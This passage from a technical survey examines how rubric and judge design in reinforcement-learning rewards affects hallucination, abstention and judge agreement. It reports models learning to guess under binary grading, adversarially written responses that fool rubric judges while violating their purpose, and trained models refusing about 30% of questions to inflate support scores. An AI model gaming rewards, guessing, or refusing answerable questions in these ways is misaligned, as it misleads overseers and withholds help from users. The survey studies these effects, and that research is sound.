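| Rewarded | +2 correct, +1 declined, −1 wrong | 0.70 | −0.26 | 1.00 |
| Left out | Correct ÷ attempted questions | 46% | 24% | Undefined |

The older model scores highest only when abstention counts as an error. Under the next two rules, the model that always declines scores higher than both of the others, which is a risk when training on questions that the policy mostly can't answer. The third rule is the correctness part of KnowRL's reward. Leaving abstentions out lets a model improve its score by attempting only a few questions. Amatya and colleagues found that a KnowRL model's reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% while its correct answers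 fell from nine to two out of 500.

### Why grading can teach guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing after post-training partly because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a model that guesses strangers' birthdays will earn about one point per 365 attempts, whereas abstaining would earn none. Access to a search engine doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search fails.

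"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses on a ten-point rubric. An admission of ignorance might score only 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a "fair" response containing hallucinations scores 5 or 6. A rubric can therefore encourage guessing even when its scores aren't binary.

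Their proposed remedy is to include a confidence target $t$ in each question. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that maximises its expected score then answers only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$. The penalty is 1 for $t = 0.5$, 3 for $t = 0.75$ and 9 for $t = 0.9$. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but its own formula gives 3.)

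The same calculation works for any reward. If a correct answer earns $a$, a wrong answer loses $b$ and abstaining earns $s$, answering pays when the probability of being right, $p$, satisfies

$$p > \frac{s+b}{a+b}$$

For KnowRL's correctness reward, the threshold is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 2/3. The reward is equivalent to a confidence target of 2/3, although KnowRL rewards abstention and a confidence target treats it as neutral. Subtracting 1 from each KnowRL reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for a wrong answer, which are the scores under that target. In GRPO, the subtraction does not change the update.

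Rubrics also set such a threshold, usually implicitly. Suppose a response gives only a dose under the ibuprofen rubric from the first section, which has weights of 5 for the dose, 3 for no hallucinations and 2 for the warning. It scores 0.8 if the dose is right and 0 if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores 0.3 for containing no hallucinations. Guessing gives a higher expected score than abstaining if the chance of being right exceeds 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. That threshold is already far too low for a medicine, and it falls to zero if the judge decides that an abstention can't pass the hallucination criterion, so the rubric then rewards every guess.

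The mathematics in Kalai and colleagues' argument is simple and hard to dispute, but it describes a test-taker's best strategy, not what any particular training run does. It applies to real models if developers train and select them to do well on these benchmarks, which is plausible but hard to measure. The SimpleQA results show that a developer can train a model to abstain often even while popular benchmarks give no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucinations begin earlier, when a model learns to predict text, because it will make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Better grading can discourage a model from stating these errors, but it doesn't supply the missing facts.

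A threshold also works only if the policy can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. The reward's designer still has to choose the threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the abstention reward directly trades accuracy against wrong answers.

### Denominators in published hallucination rates

Benchmarks and developers publish "hallucination rates" with different denominators, so the figures aren't comparable even for the same model. Bao and colleagues' study gives rates for GPT-4o's summaries, for example, while OpenAI reports that on ordinary ChatGPT traffic with web browsing, 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were incorrect and 20.6% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim.

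| Test | Model | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document summaries, Bao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.3–65.6% | Summaries |
| ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI | GPT-4o | 12.9% | Claims |
| ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI | GPT-4o | 20.6% | Responses |
| SimpleQA, OpenAI | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 26% | All questions |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 57% | Questions not answered correctly |

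Whether errors are counted per claim or per response can change which model looks better. On ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI's o3 had a slightly lower error rate per claim (12.7%) than GPT-4o, but more of its responses contained a major error (22.0%). It also gave more correct claims per response, 7.7 compared with 6.8, and longer answers have more chances to contain an error.

The measured error rate also depends on whether only "major" errors count. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of responses contained a major incorrect claim. With 7.2 correct claims per response, a 4.5% error rate works out to about one incorrect claim for every three responses, so many of those errors must have been minor or have occurred together in the same responses.

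The Claude figure comes from a closed-book test, meaning that the model answers from memory, without documents or tools. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, and Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm behind it, gave the same reason as Kalai and colleagues for penalising wrong answers. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), defines the hallucination rate as

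$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has the best net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, give or take about six points because of rounding, but only about 13% of the questions it attempts.

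Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on the test, 4%. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, is third at 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions it can't answer. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, so it can rise as the model learns more. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 5% of the test's questions, all of which it now declines, and made no new mistakes, its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 75%.

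Rates from different versions of a test aren't comparable either. Artificial Analysis left questions that had become too easy out of version 1.1, which lowered most models' net scores. Vectara, which runs a leaderboard for document summaries, has moved to a larger and harder set of documents, so a higher hallucination rate on the new version doesn't necessarily mean a model has become less faithful.

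## How judges read an unclear criterion, and whether rewriting it helps

A definition affects training only through the judge's verdicts, which can also change for other reasons. For example, a criterion might require the ibuprofen leaflet to support every claim in a response. The table lists what might differ when a developer uses it to grade the sentence about 1969 a second time.

| What changes | Example | Should the verdict change? |
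|---|---|---|
| Definition | The criterion now forbids only false claims | Yes |
| Wording | "Makes only claims that the leaflet supports" replaces "contains no claims that the leaflet doesn't support" | No |
| Judge | Another model applies the same text | No |
| Nothing | The same judge reads the same prompt again | No |

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, distinguished between definitions that are clear but differ from paper to paper and definitions too vague for annotators to apply. Better wording can fix the vagueness but not the differences between papers. The study also found that when GPT-3.5 was asked to rate one quality of a summary, its ratings sometimes agreed better with people's ratings of a different quality. This suggests that a judge may apply a different criterion from the one it was given.

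### The same question in different words

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judge models on 880 items from datasets that people had labeled. One pair of instructions asks whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". Each judge saw every item four times, twice with each of two instructions. The wording effect is

$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on identical prompts}$$

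If a judge repeats its verdict 95% of the time on an identical prompt and 90% of the time on a reworded one, $\Delta$ is −5 percentage points. Without subtracting the 5% of verdicts that change even on an identical prompt, the effect of rewording would look twice as large, at 10 points.

| Task | Possible answers | Average $\Delta$ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
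| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | −5.7 |
| Pick the response that people preferred | A or B | −4.5 |
| Pick the more relevant passage | A or B | −3.4 |

Models from one company tend to share training data and methods, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also grouped the judges by company. In that analysis, only the effects for coherence and truth were clearly larger than two points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. Much of the coherence effect comes from the five-point scale, since it shrank to −7.4 points when they merged the ratings into "high" and "low". This supports using yes-or-no criteria in rewards.

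On the truth question, Gemma 4 31B lost 1.2 points of agreement and Magistral Small lost 14.0, so a developer can't assume that a given judge is near the average.

Subtracting noise can make an inconsistent judge look insensitive to wording, because its agreement on identical prompts is already low and rewording can't reduce it much further. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program instead of calling it directly, its agreement on identical coherence prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured wording effect shrank from −20.6 to −12.4 points. They therefore don't interpret results where agreement on identical prompts is below 90%.

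Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave five models an original prompt and four paraphrases for each of several kinds of judgment, across 12 datasets. To estimate noise, they ran identical prompts five times on 100 samples per model. They also had ten people grade answers using the same reworded instructions. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, was 0.89 when models got identical prompts and 0.80 when people got reworded ones. When models got reworded prompts, it averaged 0.40 in the breakdown by task, though the paper's text gives 0.24.

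Groundedness, the judgment closest to source faithfulness, held up best, with an average of 0.69. Even there, Kimi-K2.5 reached 0.90 and GPT-4o only 0.55.

Part of the gap arises because Bellibatlu and colleagues use raw agreement, while kappa corrects for chance. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the definition. One paraphrase replaces "understandable" with "clear and easy to comprehend", so a dense but intelligible answer could pass the original prompt and fail the paraphrase. When Subasic and colleagues asked people whether pairs of prompts set the same task, the average rating was 76 out of 100. Nobody independently rated the pairs in *JudgeSense*. An earlier version of it, since withdrawn, included a truth question in which "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings.

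Running a judge repeatedly on one prompt measures only the randomness in how the model generates its verdict, as Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Measuring the effect of wording requires running the judge on different wordings.

The judge's prompt usually stays fixed during training, so the judge's sensitivity to wording adds no noise within a run. But if a second team paraphrases the criterion, its judge will reward slightly different responses throughout that team's run, much as if the team had made a small change to the definition.

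### Reversed criteria and altered claims

It is useful for a judge's verdicts to stay the same when a criterion is reworded only if they also change when the definition changes, since a judge that gives every response the same verdict is perfectly stable under rewording.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge changes its verdict when the criterion's meaning is reversed but the answer stays the same. They used 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers by Gemma and LLaMA models. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of pairs for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

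These figures probably overstate the judge's failure. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, which aren't always strict negations of the originals. If "advises taking ibuprofen with food" becomes "advises taking ibuprofen on an empty stomach", an answer that doesn't mention food fails both, so a judge is right to keep its verdict. The researchers checked the pairs by hand but counted every unchanged verdict as an inconsistency.

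A companion test suggests that the judge is weak in general. The criterion stayed fixed, and Mistral-7B wrote one answer that met it and one that violated it. Qwen2.5-7B gave the two answers opposite verdicts, as expected, in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. A judge that misses most differences between answers will also miss differences between definitions. More capable judges can respond strongly to a new definition, as GPT-5.4 did in Valjakka and colleagues' criterion swap.

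Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, examined whether judges notice small changes to a scientific claim that affect whether it meets a fixed criterion. The criterion was whether the claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example from one group of patients to all patients. Others strengthened it, for example from "may reduce pain" to "reduces pain". Control edits changed only the format, register or word order. Three people independently decided whether each edit made the claim go further, and the analysis kept 246 edits that did and 96 controls that didn't.

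Seven judges graded the claims on a numerical scale. The researchers set a pass mark for each judge at which at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after the control edits. At those pass marks, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of control edits on average, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim's meaning. They detected 38.3% of changes in scope and 26.2% of changes in strength. They detected removed hedges least often, at 21.0%.

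Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3%. Most of the seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and a judge may detect a change without moving its grade past the pass mark. The result is still a concern for criteria about support. A response that drops the "may" from a source's claim that a drug "may" reduce pain fails the support rule, but many of these judges would probably pass it.

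Together, these experiments suggest that precise wording is necessary but not sufficient. A developer can test a judge on pairs of responses that differ only in the feature the judge should detect under the definition, such as the same answer with and without the 1969 sentence.

### Disagreement among judges and among people

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much judges differ when they apply the same text. Five open models judged whether real chatbot responses complied with 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85%. Such rules are much vaguer than a criterion about a leaflet,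 so these rates don't reliably indicate how often judges disagree about hallucinations.

People also disagree, and only partly because of the wording. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed physicians' verdicts on whether responses met the benchmark's criteria. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in these verdicts and the individual physician for 2.4%. The other 81.8% was specific to the case. The criterion accounted for only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement between physicians.

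So a few badly written criteria or unusually strict physicians can't be the main source of the disagreement. The physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variation. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. These figures may understate the role of wording, because a criterion that is unclear only in certain cases would add to the case-specific share.

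Chen and colleagues' annotators, for example, disagreed about edits that added a short description to a name, as in "ibuprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug". In one batch, one annotator judged that 32 of 46 such edits changed how far the claim went, while the other two almost never thought so. The annotators' instructions didn't cover the question. Harmless additions pose a similar problem for definitions of faithfulness.

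People also change their criteria while they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) called this "criteria drift" after studying a tool that helps people write automatic checks for model outputs. People need criteria to grade, but they also learn what their criteria should be by grading, and some criteria depend on the particular outputs they have seen. Someone who writes "no claims from outside the leaflet" may add an exemption after reading a response that correctly warns of a misprint.

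Criteria drift is a problem for rubric-based rewards because developers usually write the rubric before training, and training then produces kinds of responses that nobody had seen when they wrote it. Developers could review a sample of graded responses during training and revise the definition if needed.

### Rules of interpretation borrowed from law

Courts face the same problem with statutes, and He and colleagues adapted two legal remedies: instructing the judge how to interpret the rule without changing it, and rewriting the rule, as a government agency does when it issues detailed regulations under a vague law. The researchers tested both on 5,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

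They measured disagreement as entropy. If a share $p$ of the interpreters decides that a response complies with a rule, then

$$D = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 if the interpreters are unanimous and 1 if they split evenly. One dissenter among twelve gives about 0.41.

For the first remedy, He and colleagues wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on legal principles. For instance, a narrow strategy keeps to the rule's text, while a broad one follows its purpose. Five judge models applied each strategy to the five rules they had disagreed about most. Entropy was highest, or nearly highest, when the judges had no strategy. The best strategy varied by rule, and only a few strategies helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

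Restricting the allowed strategies can increase disagreement, although the paper argues that in theory it can't. Suppose a response passes under three of four readings and fails under the fourth. Allowing only the failing reading and one of the passing ones raises the entropy of the verdicts from 0.81 to 1 bit. A strategy helps when it leads judges to the same reading, and a developer has to test this for each criterion.

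The second remedy used a small model to propose new versions of five other rules. One judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, applied each version under all 12 strategies, and the procedure favoured versions that produced less disagreement.

| Subject of the rule | Original requirement | Revised requirement | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 → 0.027 |
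| Privacy, property and related rights | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 → 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 → 0.016 |

Disagreement almost disappeared, and most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. A pasta recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a literal reader fails it under the original rule and a purposive reader passes it. Both pass it under the revised rule, which asks for less. (The paper's discussion of the torture rule swaps the two versions, but its list of rules gives them in the order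 shown here.)

The same kind of edit would change the meaning of a hallucination criterion from "the leaflet supports every claim" to "no claim contradicts the leaflet". Judges might well agree more often, but the sentence about 1969 would now pass.

Entropy is also zero when every response passes a rule or every response fails it, and such a criterion contributes nothing to a GRPO update. A developer who rewrites criteria to reduce disagreement should therefore check that the new versions still distinguish between responses. He et al. acknowledge that their procedure doesn't guarantee agreement with what the rule's author intended. The reductions also come from one model reading each rule in 12 ways, so they don't show that different models would agree.

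### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, compared rewritten criteria with human judgments, which is the more important test. They used five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure had four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into separate clauses.
2. The five judges applied every clause to a set of development examples.
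3. A program selected the clauses with the most disagreement, up to five and at most half of the clauses for each quality.
4. The editor rewrote those clauses after seeing the examples that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it added pairs of passing and failing examples.

The procedure used no human labels. Han and Kim used them only in the evaluation, which covered news summaries (the SummEval dataset), medical conversations (HealthBench) and general dialogue (USR).

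Earlier research had found that almost any edit that adds examples or context can raise agreement, so an increase alone wouldn't show that targeting disputed clauses helped. To test this, Han and Kim created a control rubric in which the same editor, with the same instructions, rewrote an equal number of clauses drawn at random from those the program hadn't selected. A difference between the two rubrics can be attributed to the choice of clauses.

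| Dataset | Judges' alpha, compared with original | Judges' alpha, compared with control | Agreement with people, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Only the two SummEval results met both conditions. On SummEval, the choice of clauses made the judges agree with each other more, but their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The confidence interval for the change in agreement with the experts runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a large improvement is unlikely. On HealthBench, the fall in agreement with physicians was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

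The rubric with randomly chosen edits agreed with human judgments slightly more than the rubric with edits targeted at disputed clauses on all three datasets. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they don't support the idea that disputed clauses are the best ones to rewrite.

A likely reason is that the editor had no evidence of what the experts meant. It was shown how the judges disagreed and wrote a clause to make them agree, possibly on a reading the experts didn't share. The experts had rated the summaries under the original guidelines, so a clause that resolves an ambiguity differently than they did moves the judges away from the experts' ratings. Selecting clauses by disagreement also misses any clause that every judge misreads in the same way.

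The HealthBench result is weaker evidence against rewriting because the procedure edited only five of the 34 criteria and added no examples to those five. The study also tested only one editor and one round of edits.

### Repairs that use human judgments

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, use data in which people chose the better of two responses. Their method can extract a rubric from these choices, and it can audit any rubric on four points:

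- whether the criteria are well formed, for example by covering one behaviour each
- whether judges apply them consistently
- whether they help a judge predict people's choices
- how easily a bad response can earn a high score

In the last test, one model writes responses intended to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A judge scores them from 0 to 10, and another model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each high-scoring response is an exploit. The "fool rate" is the share of attempts that score at least 7 and that this model confirms as exploits.

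None of the six sources of rubrics in the study did best on every measure. High agreement between judges did not ensure a low fool rate, since judges can agree on a high score for a bad response. Inverse CAI, an existing method, had among the highest agreement (an alpha of 0.558) and the highest fool rate (51.7%). Auto-Rubric, another existing method, had an alpha of only 0.319 but the lowest fool rate (29.7%).

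The audit leads to two repairs. The first keeps only criteria on which the response people preferred usually scores higher. This raised judges' accuracy in predicting people's choices from 65.0% to 68.6%. The second shows a model the responses that wrongly scored high and has it tighten the criterion, for example by capping the score when a certain fault is present. This reduced the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell only from 0.531 to 0.519.

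These results show that a repair can address a fault that agreement doesn't reveal. The fool rates are approximate, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits the checking model identified. Over a third of the attempts still succeeded after the repair.

Selecting criteria by preference is risky when the criteria are about truth. People who like an informative answer may prefer the response with the 1969 sentence, and the method could then drop a criterion that forbids unsupported claims. They may also prefer a fluent false answer if they don't check it. Roy and colleagues exclude rubrics for goals that should override preferences, such as safety limits. Accuracy about a medicine is arguably another such goal. Tightening a criterion against exploits suits these goals better, provided the checking model has the right definition of an exploit.

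*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses human scores more directly. Its system, RULERS, turns a rubric into a fixed checklist, requires the judge to cite evidence from the text for its decisions, and uses 200 responses scored by people to adjust the judge's scores to the human scale. When GPT-4o graded student essays, RULERS reached an agreement with human scores of 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the best of four other methods, on a form of kappa that penalises larger errors more.

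Those methods didn't receive the adjustment in this comparison, though Hong and colleagues report that further tests rule this out as the only cause of the advantage. One of the simpler methods did better on summaries graded by Llama-3.1-8B. The adjustment applies to overall scores, so it can make a strict judge more lenient but can't determine whether a true statement from outside the source counts as a hallucination.

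### Choosing a repair

In a hypothetical case, three of five judges pass the sentence about 1969 under "contains no hallucinations" and two fail it. The table shows the possible effects of each repair.

| Repair | Likely effect | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Combine verdicts from several wordings | A steadier verdict from each judge | Judges that read the criterion differently still disagree |
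| Add a strategy such as "read narrowly" | More judges adopt the same reading | The developer has to know which reading is right |
| Have a model rewrite the disputed criterion | More agreement, at least in some cases | The model may choose the wrong definition |
| Select criteria by people's preferences | Verdicts closer to what readers like | Readers may like unsupported or false claims |
| Tighten the criterion against known exploits | Fewer bad responses pass | New exploits, and good responses that now fail |
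| Use a more capable judge | Fewer missed details | A capable judge can still choose the wrong definition |

None of these can determine whether the sentence should pass. The developer has to decide that from the purpose of the task and write the answer into the criterion. Rewriting works best after that decision, when the definition is known and only has to be stated clearly.

A small set of responses labeled with the intended verdicts then shows whether the judge applies the definition. It should include borderline cases such as the 1969 sentence, a correct inference, a dropped hedge and a refusal to answer. The labels also reveal errors that judges share. Zhu compared Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on checklists for science answers with known correct verdicts. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items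 accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Those five are the obvious ones to rewrite first, even if every other judge makes the same mistakes.

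## What happens to a model when the reward's definition changes

Researchers could test this directly by training the same model twice, with the same prompts, judge and settings, and changing only the definition of one criterion. In the ibuprofen example, the judge would fail the sentence about 1969 in one run because the leaflet doesn't support it, and pass it in the other because it is true. They would then grade both trained models under both definitions. They would also repeat each run several times, because two runs with identical settings can produce somewhat different models.

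None of the six studies in this section changes only the reward's definition. Most change which criteria earn a reward or how the reward combines them, and some also change the training data. They still show how strongly models respond to the content of a reward, and one includes two comparisons that come close to changing a definition alone.

### Changing how verdicts combine and what the judge reads

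In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. For long answers, a judge checked each claim against a reference text. The answer scored 1 if the reference supported every claim and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for faulty formatting and thin content. In a side experiment, the team replaced this all-or-nothing score with the share of claims the reference supported.

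The share rule gave slightly higher accuracy per claim than the all-or-nothing rule but did little to increase the number of fully supported answers. The paper shows this only in a graph, without giving the numbers. The difference may have been small because the two rules often push a model in the same direction, as in the earlier example, where both preferred the two-claim answer to the ten-claim one. They differ when every response in a group contains an unsupported claim, because the all-or-nothing rule then gives them all 0 and can't rank them, while the share rule still can.

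Wang and colleagues also varied which text the judge reads: the full reasoning, only the final answer, or a short summary of its reasoning that the model writes for the judge. Checking the full reasoning helped on FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document, but hurt on LongFact, which supplies no document. The team suspects the judge counted tentative or later corrected steps as false claims. The table compares the other two options (all figures except claims per answer are percentages).

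| Model and text checked | FACTS Grounding: fully supported answers | FActScore: supported claims | FActScore: claims per answer | LongFact: fully supported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before training | 35.0 | 19.1 | 19.7 | 32.0 |
| Answer only | 82.3 | 32.7 | 9.6 | 43.0 |
| Summary of reasoning | 79.4 | 27.2 | 11.3 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 47.1 | 28.7 | 16.6 | 38.0 |
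| Answer only | 82.4 | 52.2 | 5.2 | 74.7 |
| Summary of reasoning | 79.4 | 75.7 | 8.0 | 73.0 |

The choice of text hardly mattered on FACTS Grounding but mattered more on FActScore, where its effect went in opposite directions for the two models. Chance may explain part of these differences, because FActScore and LongFact contributed only 100 questions each and the paper reports no repeat runs.

Both rewards made the answers much shorter. The team's measure also counts an answer with no claims as fully supported, and human reviewers found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the FActScore questions.

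The short-answer part of the reward probably encouraged this caution. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 10%. Qwen3-4B answered just 2.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly before training, so it could get more reward by declining most of them. After training with a judge that read only the answer, its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0% and its correct ones from 2.7% to 0.7%.

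The model's caution also depended on the prompt. In another run, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without that instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

### Rewarding support, coverage or both

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards on Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For each model, they used the same starting point, 4,000 training prompts and settings with every reward.

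The grounding term $G$ is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the response, and 0 otherwise. Half of the prompts come with a document, and the judge checks those responses against it. The other half have no document, so the judge may rely on world knowledge. $G$ therefore applies the support rule to some prompts and something close to the factual rule to others. Every run that used $G$ mixed the two rules, so the study can't separate their effects.

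The coverage term $C$ comes from a rubric for each prompt that lists required and optional points. If a response covers $r$ of $R$ required points and $o$ of $O$ optional ones, then

$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,r/R & \text{if } r < R \\ 0.8 + 0.2\,o/O & \text{if } r = R \end{cases}$$

A complete response earns 0.8 if the rubric has no optional points. Two rewards also use a term, $W$, which is 1 if a judge prefers the response over one from the untrained model. $F$ is the number of supported sentences.

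| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Grounding only | $G$ |
| Grounding with general quality | $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1W$ |
| Grounding and coverage | $0.5G + 0.5C$ |
| Grounding, coverage and preference | $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W$ |
| Coverage only | $C$ |

The formulas determine how much a change of definition matters. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric has two required points, the dose and the warning. Response A covers both and adds the sentence about 1969, while response B gives only the dose.

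| Reward | Support rule: A, B | Factual rule: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding only | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 |
| Coverage only | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Switching from the support rule to the factual rule reverses the ranking under the combined reward, produces a tie when the reward scores only grounding, and changes nothing when it scores only coverage.

The next two tables give the results. Grounding, coverage and claims per answer are averages over four factuality tests. CL-bench grades responses with task-specific checklists. The last column is the share of creative-writing responses that a judge preferred to responses from a fixed model.

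| Qwen3-4B | Grounding | Coverage | Claims | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Grounding with general quality | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Grounding, coverage and preference | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
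| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Grounding | Coverage | Claims | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| Grounding only | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Grounding with general quality | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
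| Grounding, coverage and preference | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| Coverage only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

(For DeepSeek, the paper's appendix attaches the grounding, coverage and claim figures of the first two rewards the other way round. The two are similar enough that this doesn't affect the conclusions.)

Rewarding only grounding roughly doubled grounding on both models, but reduced coverage and hurt performance on the two tasks outside the factuality tests. Rewarding only coverage reduced grounding, increased coverage and improved performance on both outside tasks. Only the reward with all three terms beat the untrained model on grounding, coverage and both outside tasks for both models.

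The trade-off between grounding and coverage is less fixed than Wang and colleagues suggest. Training DeepSeek with a reward for both produced about as much grounding as a reward for grounding alone, with nearly three times the coverage. The same combined reward barely raised grounding in Qwen.

Qwen's average coverage also fell under the grounding-only reward mostly because of a single test, biographies written without a source. Coverage on that test dropped from about 0.39 to below 0.05 after training with every reward, including the coverage-only reward, so the grounding term can't be the cause. Under the grounding-only reward, coverage on the other three tests together fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. The clearest loss was on FACTS Grounding, where coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43 and the model made half as many claims.

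In early DeepSeek runs with the grounding-only reward, responses shrank sharply within a few steps, so the team added a penalty for answers too short to judge. The published runs include this penalty, and without it the grounding-only reward would probably have looked worse.

These experiments give strong evidence that the choice and combination of criteria affect a model, though the paper reports no repeat runs. They give weaker evidence about the effect of definitions, because every run used the same rule to decide whether a sentence was supported.

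### Adding terms to factual precision

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the reward described earlier, which combines smoothed precision, $S/(T+1)$, with optional terms for detail and for a judge's preference. Their main model's average precision on six tests rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and its supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. Supervised training on selected examples, before reinforcement learning, accounted for 10.9 points of the 23.1-point gain in precision.

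They then trained models with different terms switched on. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to the untrained model's.

| Reward terms | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (weight 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
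| Precision, preference | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| Precision, detail (0.01), preference | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
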